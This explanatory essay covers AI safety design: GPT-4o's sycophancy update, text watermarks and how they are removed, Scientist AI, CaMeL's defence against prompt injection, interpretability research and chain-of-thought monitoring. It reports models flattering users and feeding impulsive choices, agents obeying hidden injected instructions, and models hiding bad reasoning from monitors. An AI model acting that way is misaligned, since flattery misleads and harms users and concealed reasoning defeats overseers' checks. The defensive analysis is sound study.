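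People can approve of answers that aren't good for them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

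OpenAI first tried the update on a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said something felt off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have backed them up, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI trusted the user data and later called that the wrong decision.

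Once everyone had the update, users quickly began to mock it. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because of complaints, but went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

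Customers' complaints are a poor safeguard against milder flattery. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan usually can't tell whether the praise is deserved, just as Akerlof's car buyers couldn't tell a good car from a lemon. The harm can be serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some might have become ill anyway, so the cases don't show how often the chatbot was the cause.

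In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, a less validating model that outside psychiatrists judged safer. Some users complained that it was colder. That October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality.

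Some kinds of human feedback reward flattery more than others. A company can tell paid raters to mark down undeserved praise, but a user pressing the thumbs-up button has no reason to. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that hiring raters still doesn't solve the problem, because people who lack the expertise to judge an answer rely on its fluency, confidence and length. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) also saw no easy fix and thought a full solution would require companies to substantially change how they train their models.

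### What companies use alongside RLHF

Kazeev and Phan still describe RLHF as the dominant approach in 2026, but developers now have several ways to replace or supplement parts of it. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists some that need no separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, from 2023, trains the language model itself to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization needs only a verdict on whether each answer is desirable, not a comparison between two. Both are simpler than the original method, but they still train the model on what people like.

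Other methods change who or what judges the answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI model compares answers using a written list of principles. For mathematics and programming, companies also reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as running the code. A flattering tone doesn't help an answer pass, but no similar check exists for advice about a marriage.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it combined rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, following its published rules for model behaviour, and pleasing users. Someone has to decide how much each reward counts, and the April update went wrong partly because OpenAI weighted them badly. The company has since added tests for flattery and promised not to release a model that behaves badly, even if users like it.

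### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one partly at random. A watermark replaces some of this randomness with a pattern. In a simple version:

1. A secret key and the last few words of the text together select half of the vocabulary. The selection looks random and changes with every word.
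2. The model slightly raises the probability of the selected words. After "the weather was", for example, it might choose "pleasant" a little more often and "nice" a little less.
3. To test a text, someone with the key works out the selection again at each position and counts how many words belong to it.

A person who doesn't know the key will use selected words about half the time. Suppose the watermark raises this to 60 percent.

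| Length of text | Selected words expected from a person | Selected words found | Chance that a person would use that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 25 | 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 200 words | 100 | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
| 1,000 words | 500 | 600 | Less than 1 in a billion |

The test is very reliable on a long, unedited essay but almost useless on a short paragraph. Rewording also weakens it. If only half the words in the 200-word text still carry the pattern, the expected count falls to 110, which a person's own writing would reach by chance about one time in 11.

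A detector also recognises only text from models that use its key. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because it could have come from another company's model.

### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been debating a text watermark for about two years and that it had been ready for about one. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the article at length. According to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9 percent effective "when enough new text is created by ChatGPT". One insider said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

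Justin Fisher, commenting on Daily Nous, objected that "enough" could mean far more text than a student essay, and that the figure gave no information about edited text. The figure also doesn't show which kind of error makes up the remaining 0.1 percent. If the detector flagged one in 1,000 human-written essays, a university that checked 50,000 honest essays would wrongly suspect 50 students.

OpenAI surveyed the public and its own users in April 2023, and Willison (2024) quotes the results in *4th August 2024*. People around the world supported a detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69 percent thought it would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

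The survey may overstate how many users OpenAI would have lost. But most of the people who wanted the watermark were not the users OpenAI risked losing. Varian described the same problem with software that protects other people's computers. The users' answer also depended on what rivals did, so a watermark that every company had to adopt would have threatened OpenAI much less.

Willison, a programmer, concluded that a watermark would put a company at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats, who could switch to another model. A teacher commenting on Daily Nous thought it would still help, because he had found in 15 years of teaching that most students who cheat make little effort to hide it. He compared a watermark to a speed limit, which slows most drivers even though some ignore it. Another commenter pointed out that some people who avoid detection aren't cheating, since a good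 report written with AI might be rejected just because readers disapprove of AI.

OpenAI gave other reasons for its caution. According to Tom's Guide's *Watch out, students! OpenAI is about to make it impossible for you*, people could remove the watermark by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between words and then deleting that character. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to write. That concern is reasonable, because a watermark shows where the wording came from but not whether using ChatGPT was wrong.

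OpenAI said at the time that it was only considering a release, TechSpot reported. By the end of 2025, it had not announced a watermark for ChatGPT's text.

### SynthID and the European marking duty

Google faced the same technical problems but still released a watermark, SynthID, which marks text from its Gemini chatbot. The model draws several candidates for the next token using its normal probabilities, and a secret key gives each candidate a series of random-looking scores. SynthID then compares the candidates' scores in pairs, round by round, and the winner becomes the next token. Google can set this up so that, averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps its original probability.

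In October 2024, Google DeepMind researchers described in Nature a live trial of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no significant difference between the two groups. Google also published the watermarking code for other developers to use.

The trial shows that a watermark need not make answers noticeably worse, but ratings of individual answers can't show whether users would leave to avoid being caught, which was OpenAI's fear. Gemini's users also had little reason to leave, because Google did not give every teacher a way to check essays. In 2025 it began offering a detector to a limited group of testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. Losing users would probably also have hurt Google less, since it earned most of its money from advertising while OpenAI depended heavily on ChatGPT.

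The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective and reliable as far as technically feasible, and companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The requirement was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, with a few months' grace for systems already on the market.

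The duty applies to every company that offers such a system in the EU, so it addresses the situation that worried ChatGPT's users, in which one company adds a watermark and its rivals don't. But it doesn't require the kind of watermark OpenAI built. A company might instead try to attach a signed record of the text's origin, which would be lost as soon as someone copied the words into another document. And people who download a model and run it on their own computers can turn its watermark off.

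## AI agents and designs with less autonomy

RLHF and watermarks change what a chatbot writes. AI companies now also sell agents, which take actions. Given a goal, an agent plans steps, carries them out with software tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. If a customer asks about a refund for a cancelled flight, a chatbot explains the airline's rules, while an agent finds the booking in the customer's email, fills in the claim form and writes again if the airline doesn't reply.

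A chatbot user can read each answer before acting on it, but an agent may take hundreds of actions that nobody reviews, so its mistakes can do more damage before anyone notices. Some researchers want to build powerful AI with less autonomy. This would protect everyone, including people who never use it, from systems that pursue goals nobody chose. CaMeL, a more modest design, lets agents act but limits what an attacker can make them do, which mainly protects the agent's user.

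A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. The online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* gives the example of a system that gives patients whichever report it predicts will end their disease. It could choose a false report frightening enough to drive a patient to suicide, because the patient's death would also end the disease. One remedy suggested there is to work out the answer separately from how to present it.

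### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, argued that very capable AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent. Each service would do one kind of task with limited time and computing power, then stop. To design a bridge, for example, one service might propose plans, another might estimate their cost and a third might look for weaknesses, and engineers would choose among the results. Other services would help people develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving even though no part of it had long-term goals of its own.

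Drexler did not think this made agents harmless. "My intention is not to disregard agent-focused concerns", he wrote in a passage quoted by *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*. That post argues that anyone who can build a safe general system, whether or not from such parts, can probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent. It doesn't treat this as a reason to abandon the research, since every other approach has the same problem.

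Companies have adopted the division of labour but not the narrow services. For example, the agents that translated Bun into Rust divided up the work but were all copies of a general-purpose model.

### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has proposed a different way to separate intelligence from goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Scientists could use it for research, including research on building more advanced AI safely, and companies could use it to check agents' actions.

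Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace unwanted goals to two features of current training. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. RLHF then rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. The paper's alternative has three stages:

1. Software turns the training material into statements that record who said what. If a company's press release says "the drug works", the statement becomes "the company wrote that the drug works". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as established facts.
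2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely each statement is, given others. It has to consider "the drug works" as one possible explanation of why the company wrote it.
3. When a user asks a question, separate code gets the Predictor's answer and also asks the Predictor how likely that answer is to cause harm. If the risk is too high, the code withholds the answer.

Suppose the Predictor starts with a 30 percent chance that the drug works. It estimates that the company would announce success 95 percent of the time if the drug worked and 60 percent of the time if it didn't. After the press release, the chance that the drug works is

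0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.40.

The announcement is weak evidence because the company would probably have made it anyway. If a trial then produced a result that was 16 times more likely if the drug works than if it doesn't, the chance that the drug works would rise to about 92 percent.

Training would score the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, not on what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared the Predictor to a climate model, which "doesn't care if the answer makes us do something stupid". By contrast, a system rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions could increase its reward by making the world easier to predict.

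The check in the third stage, called the guardrail, compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. It blocks the answer if

log(odds of harm if released) − log(odds of harm if withheld) ≥ α.

If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the natural log of that chance would rise by about 2.3, so a limit of α = 1 would block the answer. People would choose the limit and decide what counts as harm. The guardrail could also check another company's agent by estimating the risk of each action before the agent takes it.

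### The safety proof and its assumptions

Even without a reward for manipulating people, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

All the Predictors that random starting settings could produce can be grouped by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

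The proof is short, but showing that *R* and *C* are small is hard because neither can be calculated directly. The paper argues that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

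The paper offers this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. The number would be very different if the mistakes had a common cause. For example, a Predictor that failed to recognise one kind of manipulation could misjudge most of those messages. If one in 100 Predictors had this flaw, *R* could be close to 1 percent.

*C* is argued to be small because training contains no signal that would steer it towards dangerous Predictors. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured *C*. Bengio and colleagues suggest a test in which researchers train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. The test would refute the claim that *R* is small if researchers found many, but it could not prove the claim.

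The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or agents built on top of the Predictor. The paper lists requirements for the first stage, which rewrites the training material, but gives no completed algorithm for it.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero had roughly 40 staff by July 2026, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). That month it announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources (LawZero, 2026). In September the Canadian and German governments promised up to C$300 million, which will pay for an office in Berlin and computing facilities in Canada (*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

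In early December 2026, LawZero described Scientist AI as still in development. It had published the design and the proof, but no working version. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In another LawZero experiment, existing language models detected when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This may help explain how models could recognise that they are in training, but it doesn't test Scientist AI.

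Those products may lack the paper's guarantees. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that early versions would be a "scrappy system" to which the mathematics probably wouldn't apply. The guarantees require training a model from scratch, which is expensive. LawZero could instead retrain an existing model with the new method and measure whether it becomes more honest, but that would be experimental evidence, not proof.

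Cost is a serious obstacle because a guardrail must be capable enough to interpret the agent's actions. Bengio said it should be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, and that donors, governments or AI companies would have to pay for training at that scale (TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). Wiblin, who conducted the interview, summarises the critics' view that the method may be less sound in practice and may come too late to matter. Scientist AI is therefore not yet at the stage SawStop's brake had reached by 2004, when manufacturers could inspect a working product before rejecting it.

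LawZero's immediate plan would at least be easier to adopt, because a company could add the guardrail to its existing agents without giving them up or waiting for its competitors. Wiblin believed in April that Anthropic used its Mythos model to monitor other copies of Mythos because it did the job better than other models. But if Mythos were deceptive, the copy monitoring it might be too. A guardrail trained differently would be a more independent check, even if it were somewhat less capable.

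### Would agents win anyway?

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems limited to giving information will lose to agents both commercially and technically. The commercial argument is that if a person has to approve and carry out every step, the system can work no faster than that person, whose wages add to the cost. For example, a route planner is useful, but a self-driving car also saves the driver's time.

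Branwen argues on technical grounds that choosing actions also makes a system more intelligent. An agent can decide which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to work on a hard problem, while a system without these choices learns from whatever people give it.

The technical argument is open to dispute. Language models acquire much of their ability by learning to predict a fixed body of text, without acting in the world. Choosing training examples is also very different from pursuing open-ended goals. Bengio adds that a good predictor can calculate which experiment would best distinguish two theories, and people can then run that experiment. The predictor could also learn practical skills from records of other agents' actions. He thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because it would have to break its reasoning into statements that it could check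 separately.

Nobody has tested that prediction, and recent experience gives some reason to doubt that practical skill simply follows from knowledge. Wiblin pointed out to Bengio that models a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and needed a lot of extra training to learn how.

The commercial argument for agents has held up better. Anthropic said in December 2025 that Claude Code, its programming agent, had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its general release, and in February 2026 it put the figure above $2.5 billion. Programming is an unusually good market for agents because tests can catch many of their mistakes, so these figures are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. They still leave little doubt that customers will pay for AI that does a job instead of explaining how to do it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website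 of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, also says that companies build agents because their users want them and it makes business sense.

LawZero seems to accept this. It says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is already researching ways to build agents on top of the Predictor. Bengio believes these agents could keep the safety guarantees, but the July paper leaves that for future work. Customers who pay for an agent benefit from its speed, but losing control of a very powerful one would also harm people who never used it. Sales are therefore weak evidence of whether the extra autonomy is worth the risk to everyone else.

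### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A company that wants to sell agents can still build them more safely. One common danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that an agent will read. The agent may follow them as if they came from its user, because a language model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

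Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), a team from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describe a defence called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the report he requested in the last meeting, and the details are in the meeting notes:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the notes. It writes a short program that will open the notes, find Bob's address and the name of the report, fetch the report and send it.
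2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It has no access to tools, so it can't carry out any instructions hidden there.
3. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who may receive it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against a set of security rules. If the report is confidential and Bob's address isn't on the list of permitted readers, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

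Separating the two models would not stop someone who altered the notes from replacing Bob's address without changing the plan, so the labels are there to catch the replacement.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. It completed 77 percent of them with its security guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run.

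CaMeL guarantees that hidden text can't make the agent take an action the rules forbid, even if the text completely fools the second model. The software around the models enforces this, so neither model has to recognise an attack. But someone has to write good rules, and users who see too many requests for approval may stop reading them. CaMeL also works poorly when the right plan depends on what a document says, since the planning model can't read the document. Its plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes improvements for business use, argues that some features of this language make it hard to prove where information can go, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

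*Operationalizing CaMeL* also compares the design with more common defences, which companies can use alongside it.

| Defence | How it works | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Look for suspicious wording | Attacks worded in a new way |
| Sandbox | Limits the files, programs and networks an agent can use | Private data sent through a permitted channel, such as email |
| CaMeL | Checks the source and destination of data before each action | False information in a summary the user reads, or actions that badly written rules allow |

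The evidence that CaMeL is technically viable is much stronger than the evidence for Scientist AI, because CaMeL's designers built it and measured its drawbacks. But they tested it on a benchmark of simulated tasks, which is far from using it in a product with millions of users.

### The security that agents shipped with

Many agents connect to email, databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The first version didn't include authentication (a way for a service to verify who is connecting), although developers could add their own. The omission mattered little when the agent and the service ran on the same person's computer, but developers soon began offering services over the internet.

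By the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Google had both said they would support MCP. A March revision added a standard way to control access but left it optional. A June revision required agents to specify which service each access token was for, so that a malicious service could not use the token elsewhere. The simple version spread first and improved later, much as "worse is better" predicts.

Authentication would not have solved prompt injection, because a genuine email service still delivers messages from strangers. To limit the risk, the MCP specification recommended that a person always be able to refuse an agent's actions. Developers also trained their models to resist hidden instructions. When Anthropic tested a browser agent in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without its new defences and 11.2 percent with them. In November it reported a rate of about 1 percent for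 a newer model in a different test. An attacker who can try thousands of times needs only a few successes, and Anthropic said that the remaining risk was still meaningful.

Developers were quicker to adopt protections that also made agents more convenient. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that let the agent work within set limits without asking permission for each step. The company said this reduced permission requests by 84 percent in its own use. CaMeL, by contrast, would have made the agent slower and left some tasks unfinished, and customers would have had trouble seeing the benefit.

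In December 2025 Google described the security design for the agent it was adding to Chrome, and said the design drew partly on CaMeL. A second model can veto the agent's actions. It sees a description of each proposed action but not the web page itself, so text on the page can't directly mislead it. Because this model can still make mistakes, Chrome's design lacks CaMeL's guarantee, but it can handle tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it reads.

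## Interpretable networks and readable reasoning

CaMeL and Chrome's second model restrict what an agent can do, but neither reveals why the agent chose an action. A developer who could read a model's reasoning might catch a harmful plan that doesn't show in its answers before the agent carried it out. This would protect users and anyone else affected by powerful AI. Some researchers have tried to build networks whose inner workings people can follow, but these have been too expensive for the leading models. Models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language are now common because doing so improved their answers.

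### Why a standard network is hard to read

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on, often after replacing a negative total with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up all of these numbers, but a large language model has billions of weights, and no programmer decided what any of them should mean. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) compares understanding such a network to understanding a roundworm whose 302 neurons biologists mapped completely in the 1980s, though they still argue about what the wiring does.

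Many researchers think networks also pack several concepts into the same neurons, which they call superposition. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. The network can give each concept its own direction on a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. To check for a concept, a later neuron multiplies the two neurons' values by that concept's coordinates and adds the results. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and the network discards the negative results. Two neurons can therefore represent three concepts, provided the concepts rarely occur together. But a researcher watching the first neuron will see it react to all three.

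Tools for interpreting such a network can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

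### Rudin's case for simple models

In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that always matched the original model could replace it. An explanation that matches it 90 percent of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

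Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues wrote software that searches for the best short list of rules, and it produced this one for predicting an arrest within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
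3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) found that such rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS. The lists also treated black and white defendants about as unevenly as COMPAS did. Being readable did not make them fair, but it made the likely cause of the uneven treatment easier to see, because the rules used only age, sex and past crimes.

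Rudin helped write that paper, but other researchers have found the same pattern. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) cites several studies in which simple models predicted reoffending as well as opaque ones. It adds that a judge using a readable model can allow for facts missing from the database. With a secret score, the judge can't tell which facts the program has already counted.

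Readable models therefore worked for this task, but courts still paid for COMPAS. Rudin attributed this partly to commercial incentives, since a company can charge for a secret formula but would struggle to sell four rules that anyone can copy. A mistaken prediction also harms the defendant or the public, not the company that made it.

Her claim about accuracy was mainly about data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, which a rule can refer to directly. Text has no equivalent columns, since a word like "bank" means little until the surrounding words show whether the subject is money or a river.

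*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) goes further and argues that readable rules can never capture what makes language models useful. In the 1980s, programmers interviewed experts and turned their knowledge into if-then rules, but the resulting "expert systems" succeeded only in narrow fields. Cheng reasons that a complete set of readable rules for a language model would be an expert system, and that expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such set can exist. This doesn't follow, because the old systems contained only rules that people wrote by hand. Their failure is weak evidence about a much larger set extracted from a trained network, though it does suggest that a list of rules as short as Rudin's won't replace a chatbot.

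### Forcing most connections to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models readable from the start. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily contribute to many unrelated computations.

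The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance, replacing the output of each removed part with its average value. They called the remaining parts a circuit. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary "dense" networks that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, which is good evidence that the network relied on it.

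One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit had nine connections and worked in two steps:

1. One neuron detected the opening quotation mark, and another recorded whether it was single or double.
2. At the end of the text, a later part of the network looked back to the mark, copied its type and predicted the matching one.

Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets incorrectly. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about an untested case is much stronger evidence for an explanation than plausibility alone.

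The alignment tax was enormous, since sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, a model that normally costs $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Some of the gap may come from increasing returns, because chip makers and programmers have spent years making dense networks fast. Gao and colleagues saw plenty of room to make sparse networks more efficient, but thought they were unlikely ever to match dense ones.

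The researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Complex behaviour in a large model would involve far bigger circuits, and people would probably need AI to help interpret them.

A cheaper way to use sparse models would be to train one alongside an existing dense model and translate between their internal states. In early tests, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model made the dense model choose the other mark. Researchers might one day use this to study a single dangerous behaviour, such as deception, without making the whole model readable.

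### Larger readable models in 2026

Other researchers build readable concepts into the network and leave its weights dense. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network scores the input for named concepts, and another part predicts the output from those scores alone. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, these models often lose accuracy because the list of concepts leaves out something the task requires. Some designs add an unlabelled channel for the missing information, but people can't read that channel.

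A concept bottleneck with a longer list of concepts should lose less information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 concepts, and its designers hope to reach millions. Earlier models of this kind were much smaller and had far fewer concepts. Steerling adds up the concepts' contributions, so a user can see how much each one counted towards an output. The contributions still don't show how a model decided that a concept applied, because a concept bottleneck can use an ordinary opaque network to score the concepts.

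Work on sparse networks has continued at small scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could describe the individual function of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights. This was not true of the dense models tested for comparison.

All this effort would be largely unnecessary if standard networks were already readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a widely discussed 2026 essay from the AI startup Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons. Using better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, if their positive and negative activity is counted separately, and that only 2 to 4 percent remain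 unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be connected. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. The two figures measure different things, because a model's decisions depend on how huge numbers of neurons combine, and even a mechanic who can name nearly every part of an engine may not know how the parts work together.

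Some independent evidence supports the practical side of Cammarata's argument. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Neurons are therefore useful without extra training, though they are far from fully explaining how a model works.

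### Reasoning in words

Unlike readable networks so far, written reasoning works in the most capable models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a model solved more problems when the examples in its prompt included worked steps. Their largest model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 18 to 57 percent.

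Writing out steps helps because a model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes. To work out 17 × 24 + 96 in one go, it has to do both the multiplication and the addition within that limit. If it first writes "17 × 24 = 408", it can read 408 back and only has to add 96. People can read these steps because the model learned to write from human text.

Companies later trained models to reason at length before answering, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. OpenAI released the first prominent example, o1, in September 2024. The company showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full text. OpenAI could check that text for signs of misconduct by the model, but outsiders mostly could not.

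Developers didn't have to spend extra on this safety benefit, since the model needed to write out its reasoning anyway. But a model can do part of its reasoning internally without writing it down, or write a tidy justification for an answer it reached another way.

### Reasoning in numbers

Writing each step as a word is also wasteful. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while 4,000 internal values at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits. In latent reasoning, the model skips the word and feeds its internal values back in as the next input. It may do this many times before it writes anything a person can read.

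Shibo Hao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested the idea on GPT-2, a small model, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

| Test | Written reasoning: correct | Written reasoning: average steps | Latent reasoning: correct | Latent reasoning: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 42.9% | 25.0 | 34.1% | 8.2 |
| Logic puzzles that need planning | 77.5% | 49.4 | 97.0% | 14.2 |

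Latent reasoning used about a third as many steps in both tests, but it was more accurate only on the puzzles, possibly because a list of numbers can represent several options at once, while a written step usually commits the model to one. Latent reasoning is also harder to train. A model can learn to write from billions of pages of human text, but there are no human-written examples of latent steps. Each latent step also depends on the one before, so computers can't process them all at once as they can with existing text.

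These results come from a very small model, so they are weak evidence of how much a large one would save. But if a company could get equally good answers in a third of the steps, keeping the reasoning in words would mean paying for three times as many steps. Customers pay for the answer, and many never see the full reasoning.

### How long will reasoning stay readable?

In July 2025, more than 40 researchers from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint statement, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues). They called readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity". They argued that it was worth monitoring because a standard model has to use the text as working memory on hard enough tasks, so a complicated harmful plan would probably leave traces there.

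The statement described several ways this could be lost. A model rewarded only for correct answers might drift into shorthand that people can't follow. Developers might train the reasoning to look polite or safe, and latent reasoning might remove the need for text. OpenAI had already found that penalising bad thoughts in written reasoning teaches models to hide them, a result Henry also cites. The researchers asked developers to measure how well people could monitor each model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models, but they did not ask for a ban on latent reasoning.

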